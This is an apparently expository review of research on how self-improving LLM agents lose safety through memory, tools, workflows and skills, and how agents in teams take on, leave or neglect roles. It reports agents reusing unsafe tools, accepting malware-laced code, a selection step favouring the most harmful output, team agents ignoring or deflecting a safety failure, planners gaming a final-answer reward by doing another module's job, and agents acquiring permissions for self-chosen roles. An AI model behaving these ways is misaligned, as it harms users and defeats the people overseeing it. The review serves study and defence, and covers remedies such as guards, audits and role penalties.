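Shao and colleagues tested the tools that agents write by giving agents based on eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but riskier, such as unpacking an archive with a file path that pointed outside the folder and could overwrite system files. The agents handled the riskier task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about half of these failures, the tool itself had a weakness. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool without the checks that the new task required.

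A tool can be correct when the agent writes it and still cause trouble later. In another example, an agent wrote a program that made a target folder identical to a source folder and deleted any files the source lacked, as the user wanted. Later the agent reused the program to update a single database file on a live system, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. The tool's name and description matched the new task well enough, but neither included a warning that it deleted files.

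Shao and colleagues don't compare the 65.5% with a rate for agents that have no stored tools, which might write equally unsafe code when they first meet the riskier task. Liu and colleagues report a failure rate of zero for every model before self-improvement and 24% to 56% afterwards. But they count a failure only if the agent reuses a stored tool, so the rate for agents without stored tools has to be zero. The experiments show that agents often build and reuse unsafe tools, but not that agents with their own tools are less safe than agents without them.

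Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The highest refusal rate among six models was 7.28%. The newer models in the February 2026 report accepted between 82% and 95%. The test measures vulnerability to a deliberate attack, a weakness the models had from the start. Growth makes this weakness matter more, because an agent that looks for its own tools will encounter far more unfamiliar code than one with a fixed set.

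### A vote that favours the most complete answer

In the workflow experiment, the optimiser AFlow started with a workflow that called Qwen2.5-72B once per problem. After 20 rounds of optimisation on ordinary coding problems, accuracy had risen from 81.6% to 93.3%. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and had the model select the most consistent one. Refusals of malicious-code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and completions rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing in the workflow looks dangerous.

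Shao and colleagues traced the change to the selection step. One request was for a program that receives commands from a criminal's server and sends spam. Two of the three answers only simulated contacting the server by printing a message, while the third connected to it. The model chose the third because it matched the description of the requested program most fully. Choosing the fullest match is right for an ordinary coding problem, but for malware it selects the most harmful answer.

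Rough arithmetic suggests that the step treated refusals in the same way. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals about 5% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. A true majority vote would have kept refusals at about 30%. The observed rate fits a step that selects working code whenever at least one attempt contains some, but this is only an indication, because attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. Refusals could have fallen without the model becoming more willing to write malware, because the workflow gave it three chances to comply and kept the result if it did so once.

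### Harm done, and harm that nobody requested

Most of these tests count refusals or completed harmful tasks, and both measures can mislead. An agent may fail to refuse and then do nothing dangerous, or it may do damage on the way to a goal it never reaches. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the unsafe actions that agents carried out. They tested agents based on five models and gave them skills (reusable written procedures) drawn from harmless work. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a phone, but the agent with skills recognised the danger and turned the microwave on anyway.

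Across three benchmarks, the skills raised both success on harmless tasks and the rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by 10.3 points. Zhang and colleagues found that 50 of 151 runs that had been safe without skills became unsafe with them. In 24 of these, the agent didn't achieve the harmful goal, so a count of completed tasks would have missed them. The researchers then refined the skills over 100 steps, using only feedback from harmless tasks. Success on harmless tasks rose by another 9.6 points, and the rate of unsafe actions by another 4.9. The models were fairly small, such as GPT-5.4-nano, but the results answer the objection that weaker refusals might be harmless in practice.

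This risk still depends on somebody making a harmful request. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) instead tested personal assistants on everyday work with a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. The assistants could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools while under ordinary pressure to be quick and complete. They then faced new tasks that they could finish safely. One assistant had written a tool that left private details in unless the caller asked for them to be removed. Others turned an instruction that suited one task into a rule for all later ones.

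Das and colleagues criticise the earlier work by Shao and colleagues for comparing averages without showing that self-improvement caused particular failures. They therefore paired each changing assistant with an unchanging copy. In the final set of tests, the changing assistants failed on safety 43.9% of the time and the copies never did. That contrast is partly artificial, because a search program had rewritten the tasks to find cases where only the changing assistant failed. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks, the changing assistants failed 32% of the time (1,105 failures) and the copies 24% (833). Even this gap probably overstates the everyday risk, because the search favoured such cases throughout. But the models were recent, the requests were ordinary, and the difference is much too large to be chance.

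### Gradual and sudden losses

Self-training changes the parameters a little at every step, so safety tends to decline gradually. When Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, they found that safety declined steadily, with no obvious turning point. A memory can take effect all at once, because the system copies the whole stored case into the prompt. The refund with the high rating had no effect until the agent stored it, after which it was available for every similar question. The test may also have made the change look more abrupt than it was, since with ten questions the score could not change by less than ten points.

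Memory can weaken safe behaviour early rather than causing a late collapse. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply at the start and then levelled off, although in runs of more than 800 steps the agents continued to become less safe. The rise probably levelled off because the system fetched only the three most relevant memories for each step, so once the agent had a few that fitted most situations, additional ones changed little. Changes to the workflow take effect all at once, when the new version goes into use. A faulty tool can sit in the library for months without causing trouble until a task breaks one of its assumptions.

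### How far the fixes went

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for most of the problems they found. The table gives percentages before the agent changed, after it changed, and after the remedy.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7B base) | Safe answers | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Memory of coding strategies | Refusals of malicious-code requests | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
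| Hand-written memories of ratings | Unsafe answers | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Workflow with selection step | Refusals of malicious-code requests | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

The researchers gave the model extra training on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. This recovered most of a small loss in safety, but somebody would have to repeat it as the agent continued to train itself. For memory, they added a note that past cases were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently. The note restored less than a third of the lost refusals, but the agent's success at software repair stayed at 60%, so there is little reason not to use it. In the workflow, they told the model to avoid harmful answers when choosing which answer to use. They could do this only after finding which step caused the problem, and a later round of optimisation might produce the same fault in a different step.

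Reminders worked best against malicious downloads. When the prompt asked for a safety check, refusals by Qwen3-235B rose from 7.28% to 69.0%, which suggests that the model could recognise much of the malicious code but hadn't checked for it. Liu and colleagues found an even larger effect in some newer models. Gemini 3 Pro went from accepting 95% of the infected projects to under 3%, though Doubao-seed-1.8, a ByteDance model, still accepted 83%. The team's reminders about memory were much less reliable. GPT-5.2 stopped giving unsafe answers in sales but kept giving them in every customer service case.

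Another approach is to store the agent's refusals in its memory as well as its successes. Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced unsafe behaviour but also made agents refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a guard that checks each proposed action before it is carried out. The guard cut the rate of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents kept some of their gains on harmless tasks. It limits the damage an agent can do without restoring the agent's earlier disposition, so it has to detect the danger each time.

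### Agents that write their own safety tools

A fixed guard may become less effective as the agents it checks and the risks they face change. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that improves its guards the way other agents improve their tools. When EVOLVE meets an unfamiliar risk, it writes a small program to detect that risk, combines the program with similar ones from its library, and saves the result for later. On three benchmarks, it distinguished safe from unsafe behaviour better than four existing defences, with F1 scores (which account for both false alarms and missed dangers) of 0.86 to 0.92.

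Like other tools that agents write, some of these safety tools contained security vulnerabilities. With two of the models, more than 20% of the new tools were vulnerable, and with GPT-4o the share reached 50% for tasks that involved household devices. Yang and colleagues therefore added a separate agent that audits each tool before it enters the library. The share of vulnerable tools then fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for finance tasks with GPT-4o.

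This supports a proposal that Shao and colleagues made but did not test, to scan every new tool before storing it and check it again when the agent reuses it in a new setting. The second check may well be harder. A language model judged the audited tools against ten categories of known coding weakness, and the program that made two folders identical might have passed because its code did exactly what its first user wanted.

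## Roles that agents choose for themselves

An agent's job can change, as well as its abilities and habits. The shop's agent took on a job nobody had given it when its refund figures began to determine what customers received.

### A role as an office

Researchers who designed teams of software agents in the 1990s borrowed the idea of a role from human organisations. *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, 1999) compares a role to an office such as prime minister, which exists whether or not anyone holds it. The holder can change, one person can hold several roles, and many people can hold the same role, as a company's salespeople do. The paper defines a role by its responsibilities, its permissions (the resources its holder may use) and its protocols (set ways of dealing with the holders of other roles).

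Wooldridge and colleagues use the running example of a role that keeps an office coffee pot full. The holder must refill the pot when it is empty, tell the workers when there is fresh coffee, and make sure the stock of coffee never runs out. To do this, it is allowed to check whether the machine is full and to update the stock record. The example separates the tasks the holder must do from the conditions it must maintain, such as keeping coffee in stock, which Wooldridge and colleagues call safety responsibilities. These are easy to leave out of an agent's instructions, because nothing visible happens as long as the agent meets them.

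*A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) presents Moise+, a formal language for describing organisations of agents, and illustrates it with a football team. Each role has a minimum and maximum number of holders, so a program can tell when a necessary role is empty. The team needs exactly one leader and one or two coaches. An agent may hold two roles only if the specification makes them compatible. Permissions and obligations also belong to the role. The goalkeeper may launch an attacking plan, and the other players must then join in.

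Writing an obligation down doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet it, and Hübner and colleagues don't address that problem. Formal roles can also slow a team down. For *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, Jensen (2010) programmed agents to play the video game Bomberman with and without a formal organisation. Agents without one chose a new place to explore as soon as they finished the last one, while agents in a Moise+ organisation had to wait for a central program to issue their next goal.

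### What a role prompt changes

Agents in a language-model team usually get their roles from prompts. One agent is told to plan and another to review, and the designers rely on each model to follow its instructions. An agent may stop following its assigned role while the team's results stay good, which is one form of what researchers call role drift.

Yang and colleagues, whose reviewer agent held back too many answers, also tested a team without roles. They gave all three agents the same short prompt, which said they were solving a problem together and asked each for its current best answer. On competition mathematics, all three agents stated their own final answer in 85% to 98% of first rounds, depending on the model, compared with at most 12% when they had role prompts. The team had become three solvers working one after another, although part of the rise reflects the new prompt's request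 for an answer.

The role prompts therefore created a division of labour, but this didn't improve the teams' first answers. Without roles, the accuracy of the first submitted answer was about the same for two of the models and five points higher for the third. The teams without roles also did better after a wrong first answer. With the model gemma-4, they corrected 61% of their failures, compared with 22% for teams with roles, and their final accuracy was 92.1% instead of 84.6%. A likely reason is that they submitted 3.2 answers per failed problem instead of 1.3, and so received more feedback. That feedback came from an evaluator that had access to the correct answer, and few working teams have such an evaluator. A strict reviewer makes more sense where each check is expensive or unreliable.

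The researchers then tried to enforce the roles in software. The planner had to write its output in a format with no space for a final answer, and it never gave one. But in 7% to 19% of the first rounds that a model judge examined, the judge found no real division of labour, because the planner could work through the whole problem without stating the result. Software can control what an agent hands over more easily than it can control which work the agent does. Agents also kept producing output in the wrong format, and 8% to 17% of the attempts never finished.

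### Taking on a role and playing a character

Role-taking means that an agent assumes a function nobody assigned to it. People also use "role" for a character that a chatbot plays, which is a separate matter. The shop's agent could write every message in the voice of a Victorian shopkeeper and still only answer questions about orders, or it could start setting refunds without any change in tone. One way to recognise role-taking is to ask what would be left undone if the agent stopped. Staff would have to work out each refund themselves if the agent stopped setting them, but they would have nothing extra to do if it dropped the Victorian voice.

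An agent's title is weak evidence of whether it has taken on a role. An agent that calls itself the chief financial officer has taken on that role only if other agents or people act on its decisions. This makes the experiments harder to interpret, because it is much easier to count titles or classify messages than to establish who depends on whom.

### Teams that chose their own roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) argues that designers should stop assigning roles to capable agents. The evidence comes from about 25,000 task runs with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic business problems, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. The study mainly compared four coordination protocols, which determine when each agent acts and what it knows at that point.

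| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it starts work | Quality in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent for itself | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent for itself | The roles that the others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent for itself | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

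The pilot used eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini. An AI judge marked every solution out of four on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, and the quality score is the total divided by 16. In a later test with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875 (14.0 marks out of 16) and Coordinator scored 0.767 (12.3 marks), which is the 14% advantage that Dochkina reports. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, Sequential's advantage was about 12%.

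These results don't show that choosing roles caused the improvement. Agents in the Sequential teams could also read their predecessors' finished work, whereas agents in the Coordinator teams worked in parallel from a plan. Broadcast and Shared also let agents choose their roles, and both scored about a fifth lower than Coordinator. Dochkina attributes Shared's low score to agents duplicating roles because they couldn't see what the others were doing.

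A smaller comparison isolates the choice of role better. Teams of eight agents either chose their roles or had fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves and weaker ones need a fixed structure. That may be right, but this comparison includes only one weaker model, and that model gained 12% from Sequential. Reading finished work seems to have helped both models, whereas choosing roles helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly and hurt GLM-5.

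Teams of eight agents used 5,006 different role names across their tasks. Dochkina's Role Stability Index measures how far agents keep the same role from task to task. It fell to nearly zero, so agents were choosing new roles for almost every task. But the number of names probably exaggerates the number of functions, since two agents could do the same work under slightly different titles. Teams of 64 agents used almost the same number of names, 5,010, which suggests that the total has little to do with how a team divides its work.

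Roles were much more stable in another set of experiments, where agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks that matched them. In these experiments, the index rose from 0.750 with four agents to 0.906 with 64. An agent with a memory, like the shop's, may therefore be more likely to settle into a new role than to invent a different one each day.

The judge is another weakness. Dochkina acknowledges that AI judges may prefer longer answers, and an agent that can build on everyone else's text might well write one. The study also compares the protocols on quality, so a team could get high marks for a plan even if one of its agents had skipped a safety check or exceeded its authority.

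*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on programming tasks, where automatic tests could detect many errors without an AI judge. Each team had 20 subtasks, which either the researchers assigned beforehand or the agents claimed as they worked. The median team with assigned subtasks was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median self-organising team was only 0.88 times as fast. Self-organising teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's work, or started a subtask before the one it depended on was ready.

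The one clear benefit of self-organisation was that faster agents could pick up work when a teammate was slow. The agents in this experiment chose tasks rather than roles, but their problems resemble those of Dochkina's Shared protocol, where agents also acted simultaneously without seeing what the others were doing. Both sets of results suggest that agents need to know what their teammates have done before they can divide work sensibly.

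### Differences that nobody assigned

Agents can behave differently from one another even when nobody asks them to choose a role. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models in a group chat and gave them a project, such as designing a food delivery app on a budget of €50,000. Each agent's system prompt contained only its name and a list of the other agents. The study covered 208 runs and 13,786 messages. Two AI judges labelled each message for behaviours such as leading the discussion, agreeing with others or contributing technical detail, and a person checked 609 of them.

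The agents' profiles were fairly distinct, with an average similarity of 0.56 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of behaviours. In groups of eight copies of one model, the similarity was 0.85, so much of the variety depended on using different models. It also depended on the prompt, since similarity among the different models rose to 0.89 when they had no system prompt. Replacing one agent's model might therefore change who leads a discussion, even if every prompt stays the same.

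When El Kandoussi ran each agent alone, only 4.2% of messages showed any of the behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with. El Kandoussi also deliberately included an eighth model that was out of service and would return only error messages, and the other agents' responses to it are more relevant to role-taking. In the 21 runs of the basic set-up, they responded to its absence 13 times. They only remarked on it in eight cases, took over its work in two, and shared the work out among themselves in three. Agents can evidently take on an absent agent's work without instructions, but they rarely did so, and the study didn't measure how well they did it.

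### A role that nobody fills

A team can also lack a role it needs. A Moise+ specification would show that a role was unfilled if its designers had declared that role necessary. A set of role prompts contains no such check, and each agent may assume the missing work is another agent's job.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having AI agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because catching 95% would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how to trade lives against money. In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program. In others a manager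 divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different coder, all running on the same model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, or 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 sepsis patients in the test data. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't consistently show a larger gap between teams and single agents. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

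An AI annotator read the transcripts to identify what the agents did. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When an agent on a team did discover this, it was more likely than a single agent to leave the problem to a teammate, argue that it didn't need fixing, or ignore it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted statistically for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the news task, where the result could be due to chance. Even the larger figure doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them but didn't control them.

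The coders were mostly doing what their roles required, which was to write their own modules, not to make the whole program safe. A coder that took on the missing function would have gone beyond its assigned role and probably saved patients, so role-taking isn't always something to prevent. But designers have good reasons to keep agents within their assignments, and a team in which every coder rewrites whatever it dislikes could be dangerous in other ways.

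Making one agent responsible for safety worked better than most alternatives. In one version, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the complete program and permission to change any file. Averaged over the five models, this raised the share of detected sepsis cases by 26 percentage points, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of using a single agent. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having coders review one another's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

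The safety lead had both a duty and the permission to carry it out, which is close to what Wooldridge and colleagues meant by a role. Having a safety lead made almost no difference with Opus 4.1 on the sepsis task, and it had little average effect on the news task without the written specification. All the models were versions of Claude. Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt that a team should choose all of its own roles. In Dochkina's largest teams, about 45% of the agents sat out. That is efficient if the rest cover everything that matters, but high average quality doesn't show that some agent always took responsibility for safety.

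### Permissions when roles are fluid

Companies often attach permissions to roles. A new bookkeeper gets access to the accounts because someone with authority appointed them to that role. If an agent chooses its own role and the permissions come with it, it is in effect granting itself those permissions. An administrator also could not prepare a list of permissions for each of 5,006 role names.

Even a fixed role can be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a support assistant, whose permissions should depend on the user, the customer relationship, the state of the case and how sensitive it is. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes setting permissions separately for each task. Companies assigned permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every piece of an employee's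 work. But an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out which permissions the agent needs. Withholding all other logins prevents the agent from misusing them, even if it becomes more capable.

This suits agents with changing roles as long as someone else assigns the tasks. It is harder when agents divide the work among themselves, because the agent requesting a permission may also be the one describing the task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that has the authority to approve it. An agent's announcement that it is now handling refunds could prompt the system to consider giving it access to payments, but shouldn't count as approval. Dochkina would let agents organise most of their own work but keeps some decisions for people, including those about an organisation's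 mission and values.

Permissions also need to end when a role does. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found many methods for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire. It uses the term "privilege drift" for cases where a permission granted for one purpose gradually comes to cover another. An agent that takes a new role for every task and keeps the permissions from each could eventually do almost anything in the company. It could also combine roles that people normally keep apart, such as calculating a refund and approving it. The compatibility rules in Moise+ would prevent such combinations if the system applied them to everything an agent had done on a case, whatever role it claimed at the time.

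Such controls could have stopped the shop's agent from paying refunds, but not from deciding their size, because it needed no new permission to suggest a figure.

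## How agents leave the roles they were given

An agent can also stop doing its assigned job, again without any new permission. Suppose the shop has one agent look up the current returns policy and another answer customers using what the first finds. After some months, the second agent has learnt the policy and ignores the text it receives. As long as the policy stays the same, its answers are correct and nobody notices.

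In role drift, an agent outgrows its specification. It stops performing its assigned function but still serves its purpose, and the overall result stays good or improves.

### Goal drift and persona drift

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as the displacement of the overall goal by a temporary subgoal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) produced an example in *Inherited Goal Drift* with a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the agent to pursue low emissions until it had passed a threshold, and then to pursue profit. In one version, a weak model ran the fund until ten steps after the goal changed, and then newer models took over. Most of them recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they kept low-emission shares that they should have sold. Unlike role drift, goal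 drift of this kind makes the result worse.

Shen and colleagues also count it as goal drift when a verifier keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough. The verifier is still performing its role, but so strictly that the team may never finish.

In persona drift, an assigned character fades over a conversation. If the shop's agent writes as a Victorian shopkeeper, it may sound like an ordinary chatbot again after a few dozen messages. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models can stray from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the original prompt has less influence as the conversation grows.

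Length alone can't explain the drift. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the default assistant persona in long programming sessions in *ContextEcho*. A model that said in a fresh chat that it had no preferences might name Python as its favourite language after hours of coding. They compared each session with meaningless text of the same length, and 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session, on a scale from 0 to 3. The change often appeared by the earliest point they measured and didn't grow steadily after that. Persona drift doesn't imply role drift, because an agent with a favourite programming language may still do its assigned work well.

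### A planner that gave away answers

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained two question-answering systems and measured whether each part kept to its role. Each part was a language model with one job. The parts were simpler than most agents but, like them, divided the work through role prompts.

In one system, a planner received a question that takes several steps to answer, along with relevant passages of text. It had to split the question into two to four simpler ones for a much smaller model, the solver. Under its prompt, the planner was supposed to refer to earlier answers by number instead of writing them out. One question asked which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The planner first asked where Imperial, Texas, is. It should then have asked which counties are near "#1", but it wrote "Pecos County" instead of the number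 because it had found the location in the passages. The solver still had to name the neighbouring county, but the planner had already worked out where Imperial is, which was the solver's job.

Cao and colleagues trained the system by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the solver's final answer. The share of the planner's sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 14% before training to 60% after ten passes through the training questions. The rise was abrupt, with the share tripling in a single pass after the fourth. Accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.55 over the ten passes, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the training was going well.

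When the researchers removed the passages, accuracy fell to 0.05. The planner was therefore finding most of the answers in the passages, which a more capable solver could have done itself.

### A reader that stopped using its evidence

The other system answered yes-or-no questions using text from Wikipedia. One model wrote a search query, a conventional search program fetched a passage, and a second model, the reader, had to answer from that passage. To test whether the reader used the passage, Cao and colleagues replaced passages with false ones that implied the opposite answer. For example, Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are both in California. If the passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, a reader that relies on it should answer that the mountains are in different states.

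Before reinforcement learning, the reader followed the altered evidence 86% of the time. Afterwards it did so 54% of the time according to the paper's text, or 59% according to its results table. A reader that ignored the passages would score about 51%. Accuracy on the unaltered questions rose during training, as it had with the planner, but the reader drifted from its role gradually.

### Why a reward for the final answer has this effect

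In this kind of training, the system attempts each question several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely in future and the unsuccessful ones less likely. The weak solver often fails when the planner writes an abstract sub-question, but it is more likely to succeed if the planner happens to name the county, because it then has much less to work out. Since the reward depends only on the final answer, training then reinforces everything the planner wrote in that successful attempt, including the part that violated its role.

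The reader could answer from the passage or from its own memory. The search program sometimes fetched a bad passage, which made memory the safer source. The reader may also have had another incentive to rely on memory, because its prompt included an instruction to point out when the passages didn't support an answer. Such a reply presumably earned no reward, while a guess between yes and no would be right about half the time. The trained reader's accuracy was only 0.447, worse than guessing, so it probably still declined to answer fairly often.

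Training can only reinforce behaviour that a model already tries. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on puzzles where a familiar tool sometimes stopped working. When the models' earlier training included a timely switch to another tool in one in 23 relevant decisions, 21 of 30 runs learnt to switch. When the rate was at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did, and the models became even less likely to try switching. Most runs learnt to switch for all nine puzzle rules or for none.

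This may explain why the planner changed so suddenly. It already gave away answers in 14% of its sub-questions, which is often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. Abstract sub-questions that such a weak solver could answer may have been much rarer. The comparison is only suggestive, because the puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters and the planner had 7 billion.

A shared reward can also make one agent idle. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes a trained pair in which the agent responsible for the reasoning often produced blank output and left the work to its partner. This led to wrong answers, so testing the final answers could reveal the problem, but it can't reveal role drift, because the answers get better.

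### Measuring what a role prompt does

To control role drift, Cao and colleagues first measure how much a role prompt changes a model's behaviour. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each possible token v depends on the text so far, h, and on the prompt. The researchers compare the role prompt with a neutral prompt that leaves out the instructions specific to the role. They call the difference role utility:

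u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

The utility is positive if the role prompt makes a token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. Suppose the planner can write only "#1" or "Pecos" at some point in a sub-question. The table gives invented probabilities for "#1", and the remaining probability is for "Pecos". The logarithms are natural.

| Planner | "#1" with neutral prompt | "#1" with role prompt | Utility of "#1" | Utility of "Pecos" | Gap |
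|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.4 |
| Prompt has lost its effect | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better planner, same effect | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| Worse planner, same effect | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.4 |

Before training, the role prompt raises the probability of "#1" from 0.50 to 0.80, so the utility of "#1" is log(0.80/0.50), or about 0.5. The utility of "Pecos" is log(0.20/0.50), or about −0.9. Only the difference between these utilities affects the planner's choice, because adding the same amount to both changes nothing once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The researchers therefore subtract the average from each utility, which leaves about 0.7 and −0.7.

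Their penalty, called Role Anchor, compares these centred utilities with those of a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. At each point in the text, it takes the current model's five most likely tokens and averages the squared differences. Training then maximises

expected reward − λ × penalty

where λ determines how strongly the penalty counts. In the second row of the table, the role prompt no longer has any effect. Both centred utilities have moved by 0.7, so the penalty is about 0.5. In the third row the planner has improved for other reasons, but the prompt has the same effect as before, so the penalty is zero. Without the centring, the penalty would discourage this kind of learning too.

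In the last row, the penalty is again zero because the prompt still helps as much as it did. But with the role prompt, the planner now writes "Pecos" 69% of the time, up from 20%. One weakness of Role Anchor is that it preserves the prompt's effect but lets the underlying behaviour change, so developers still have to test the behaviour directly. In the actual experiments, the planner with Role Anchor gave away answers no more often than before training.

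### What Role Anchor preserved and what it cost

The table compares the two systems near the end of training. The figures are averages over three runs.

| System | Measure | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and solver | Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Planner and solver | Sub-questions containing an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Reader | Accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader | Follows altered evidence | 0.589 | 0.869 |
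| Reader | Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |

Role Anchor removed an average of 86% of the accuracy gain in the planner system, though this estimate is uncertain (plus or minus 19 percentage points) because it comes from only three runs. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent improvement came from the planner doing the solver's job. Their analysis of the training updates supports this. The updates pointed partly in the direction that the researchers associated with role drift when there was no penalty, but hardly at all when there was one.

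The 86% still isn't an exact measure of how much of the gain came from role drift. If it were, accuracy should fall steadily as the penalty's strength, λ, increases. In tests, accuracy fell at intermediate values of λ but partly recovered at the highest, so the penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning. The solver also had only half a billion parameters, which left the planner few ways to improve the results within its role. A more capable solver might have allowed a larger gain without role drift.

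Role Anchor lowered the reader's accuracy much less, by 0.067, and the reader remained more accurate than before training. A weaker penalty seemed to improve accuracy in one comparison, from 0.34 to 0.41. But the reader without a penalty reached 0.447 in the main experiment, so a weak penalty may still lower accuracy.

All the models in these experiments were small and are now old, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the same percentages may not apply to current frontier models. The incentive to leave a role doesn't depend on model size, though, because the reward is based on the final answer and not on which agent did the work. Role Anchor requires access to a model's parameters and token probabilities, so it can't be used with models available only as an online service. It also assumes that the role prompt worked before training. The planner's prompt had only a modest effect at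 that stage, reducing the share of sub-questions with answers from 21% to 13%.

### Checking messages against a role contract

Agents may also neglect their roles without any such training. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Su, 2026) tested eight language models as senior agents that had to turn other agents' reports into a decision. It changed the reports in controlled ways, much as Cao and colleagues altered the passages they gave the reader, and measured how the decisions changed. The senior agents adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings. But in the worst cases, they followed a majority of generic reviews in 71% of decisions and left out witnesses' stated limitations in 65% of the claims they cited. These failures aren't drift if the agents behaved this way from the start. Explicit reminders of their duties reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

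Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, describe a way to enforce roles without retraining. Agent Trajectory Control gives each agent a contract that lists what its role requires and forbids, and checks every message before it enters the team's shared conversation. The researchers define role drift more broadly than Cao and colleagues do, as any message that breaches the sender's contract, regardless of its effect on the result.

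The system scores each message on four components. It uses an encoder (a program that turns text into a list of numbers) to measure how far the message is from the sender's normal work and how closely it resembles other agents' work. The other two components are whether the message contains a type of statement the role may not make, such as a recommendation from an agent that should only store information, and whether it breaks a specific rule in the contract. The system uses the encoded message to calculate a target that fits the role better, and a language model rewrites the message toward that target. In one case, an agent that carries out decisions announced that it would mark a request as approved in the shared memory. In the rewritten message, the agent left that update to another agent and waited for the verifier to confirm the approval.

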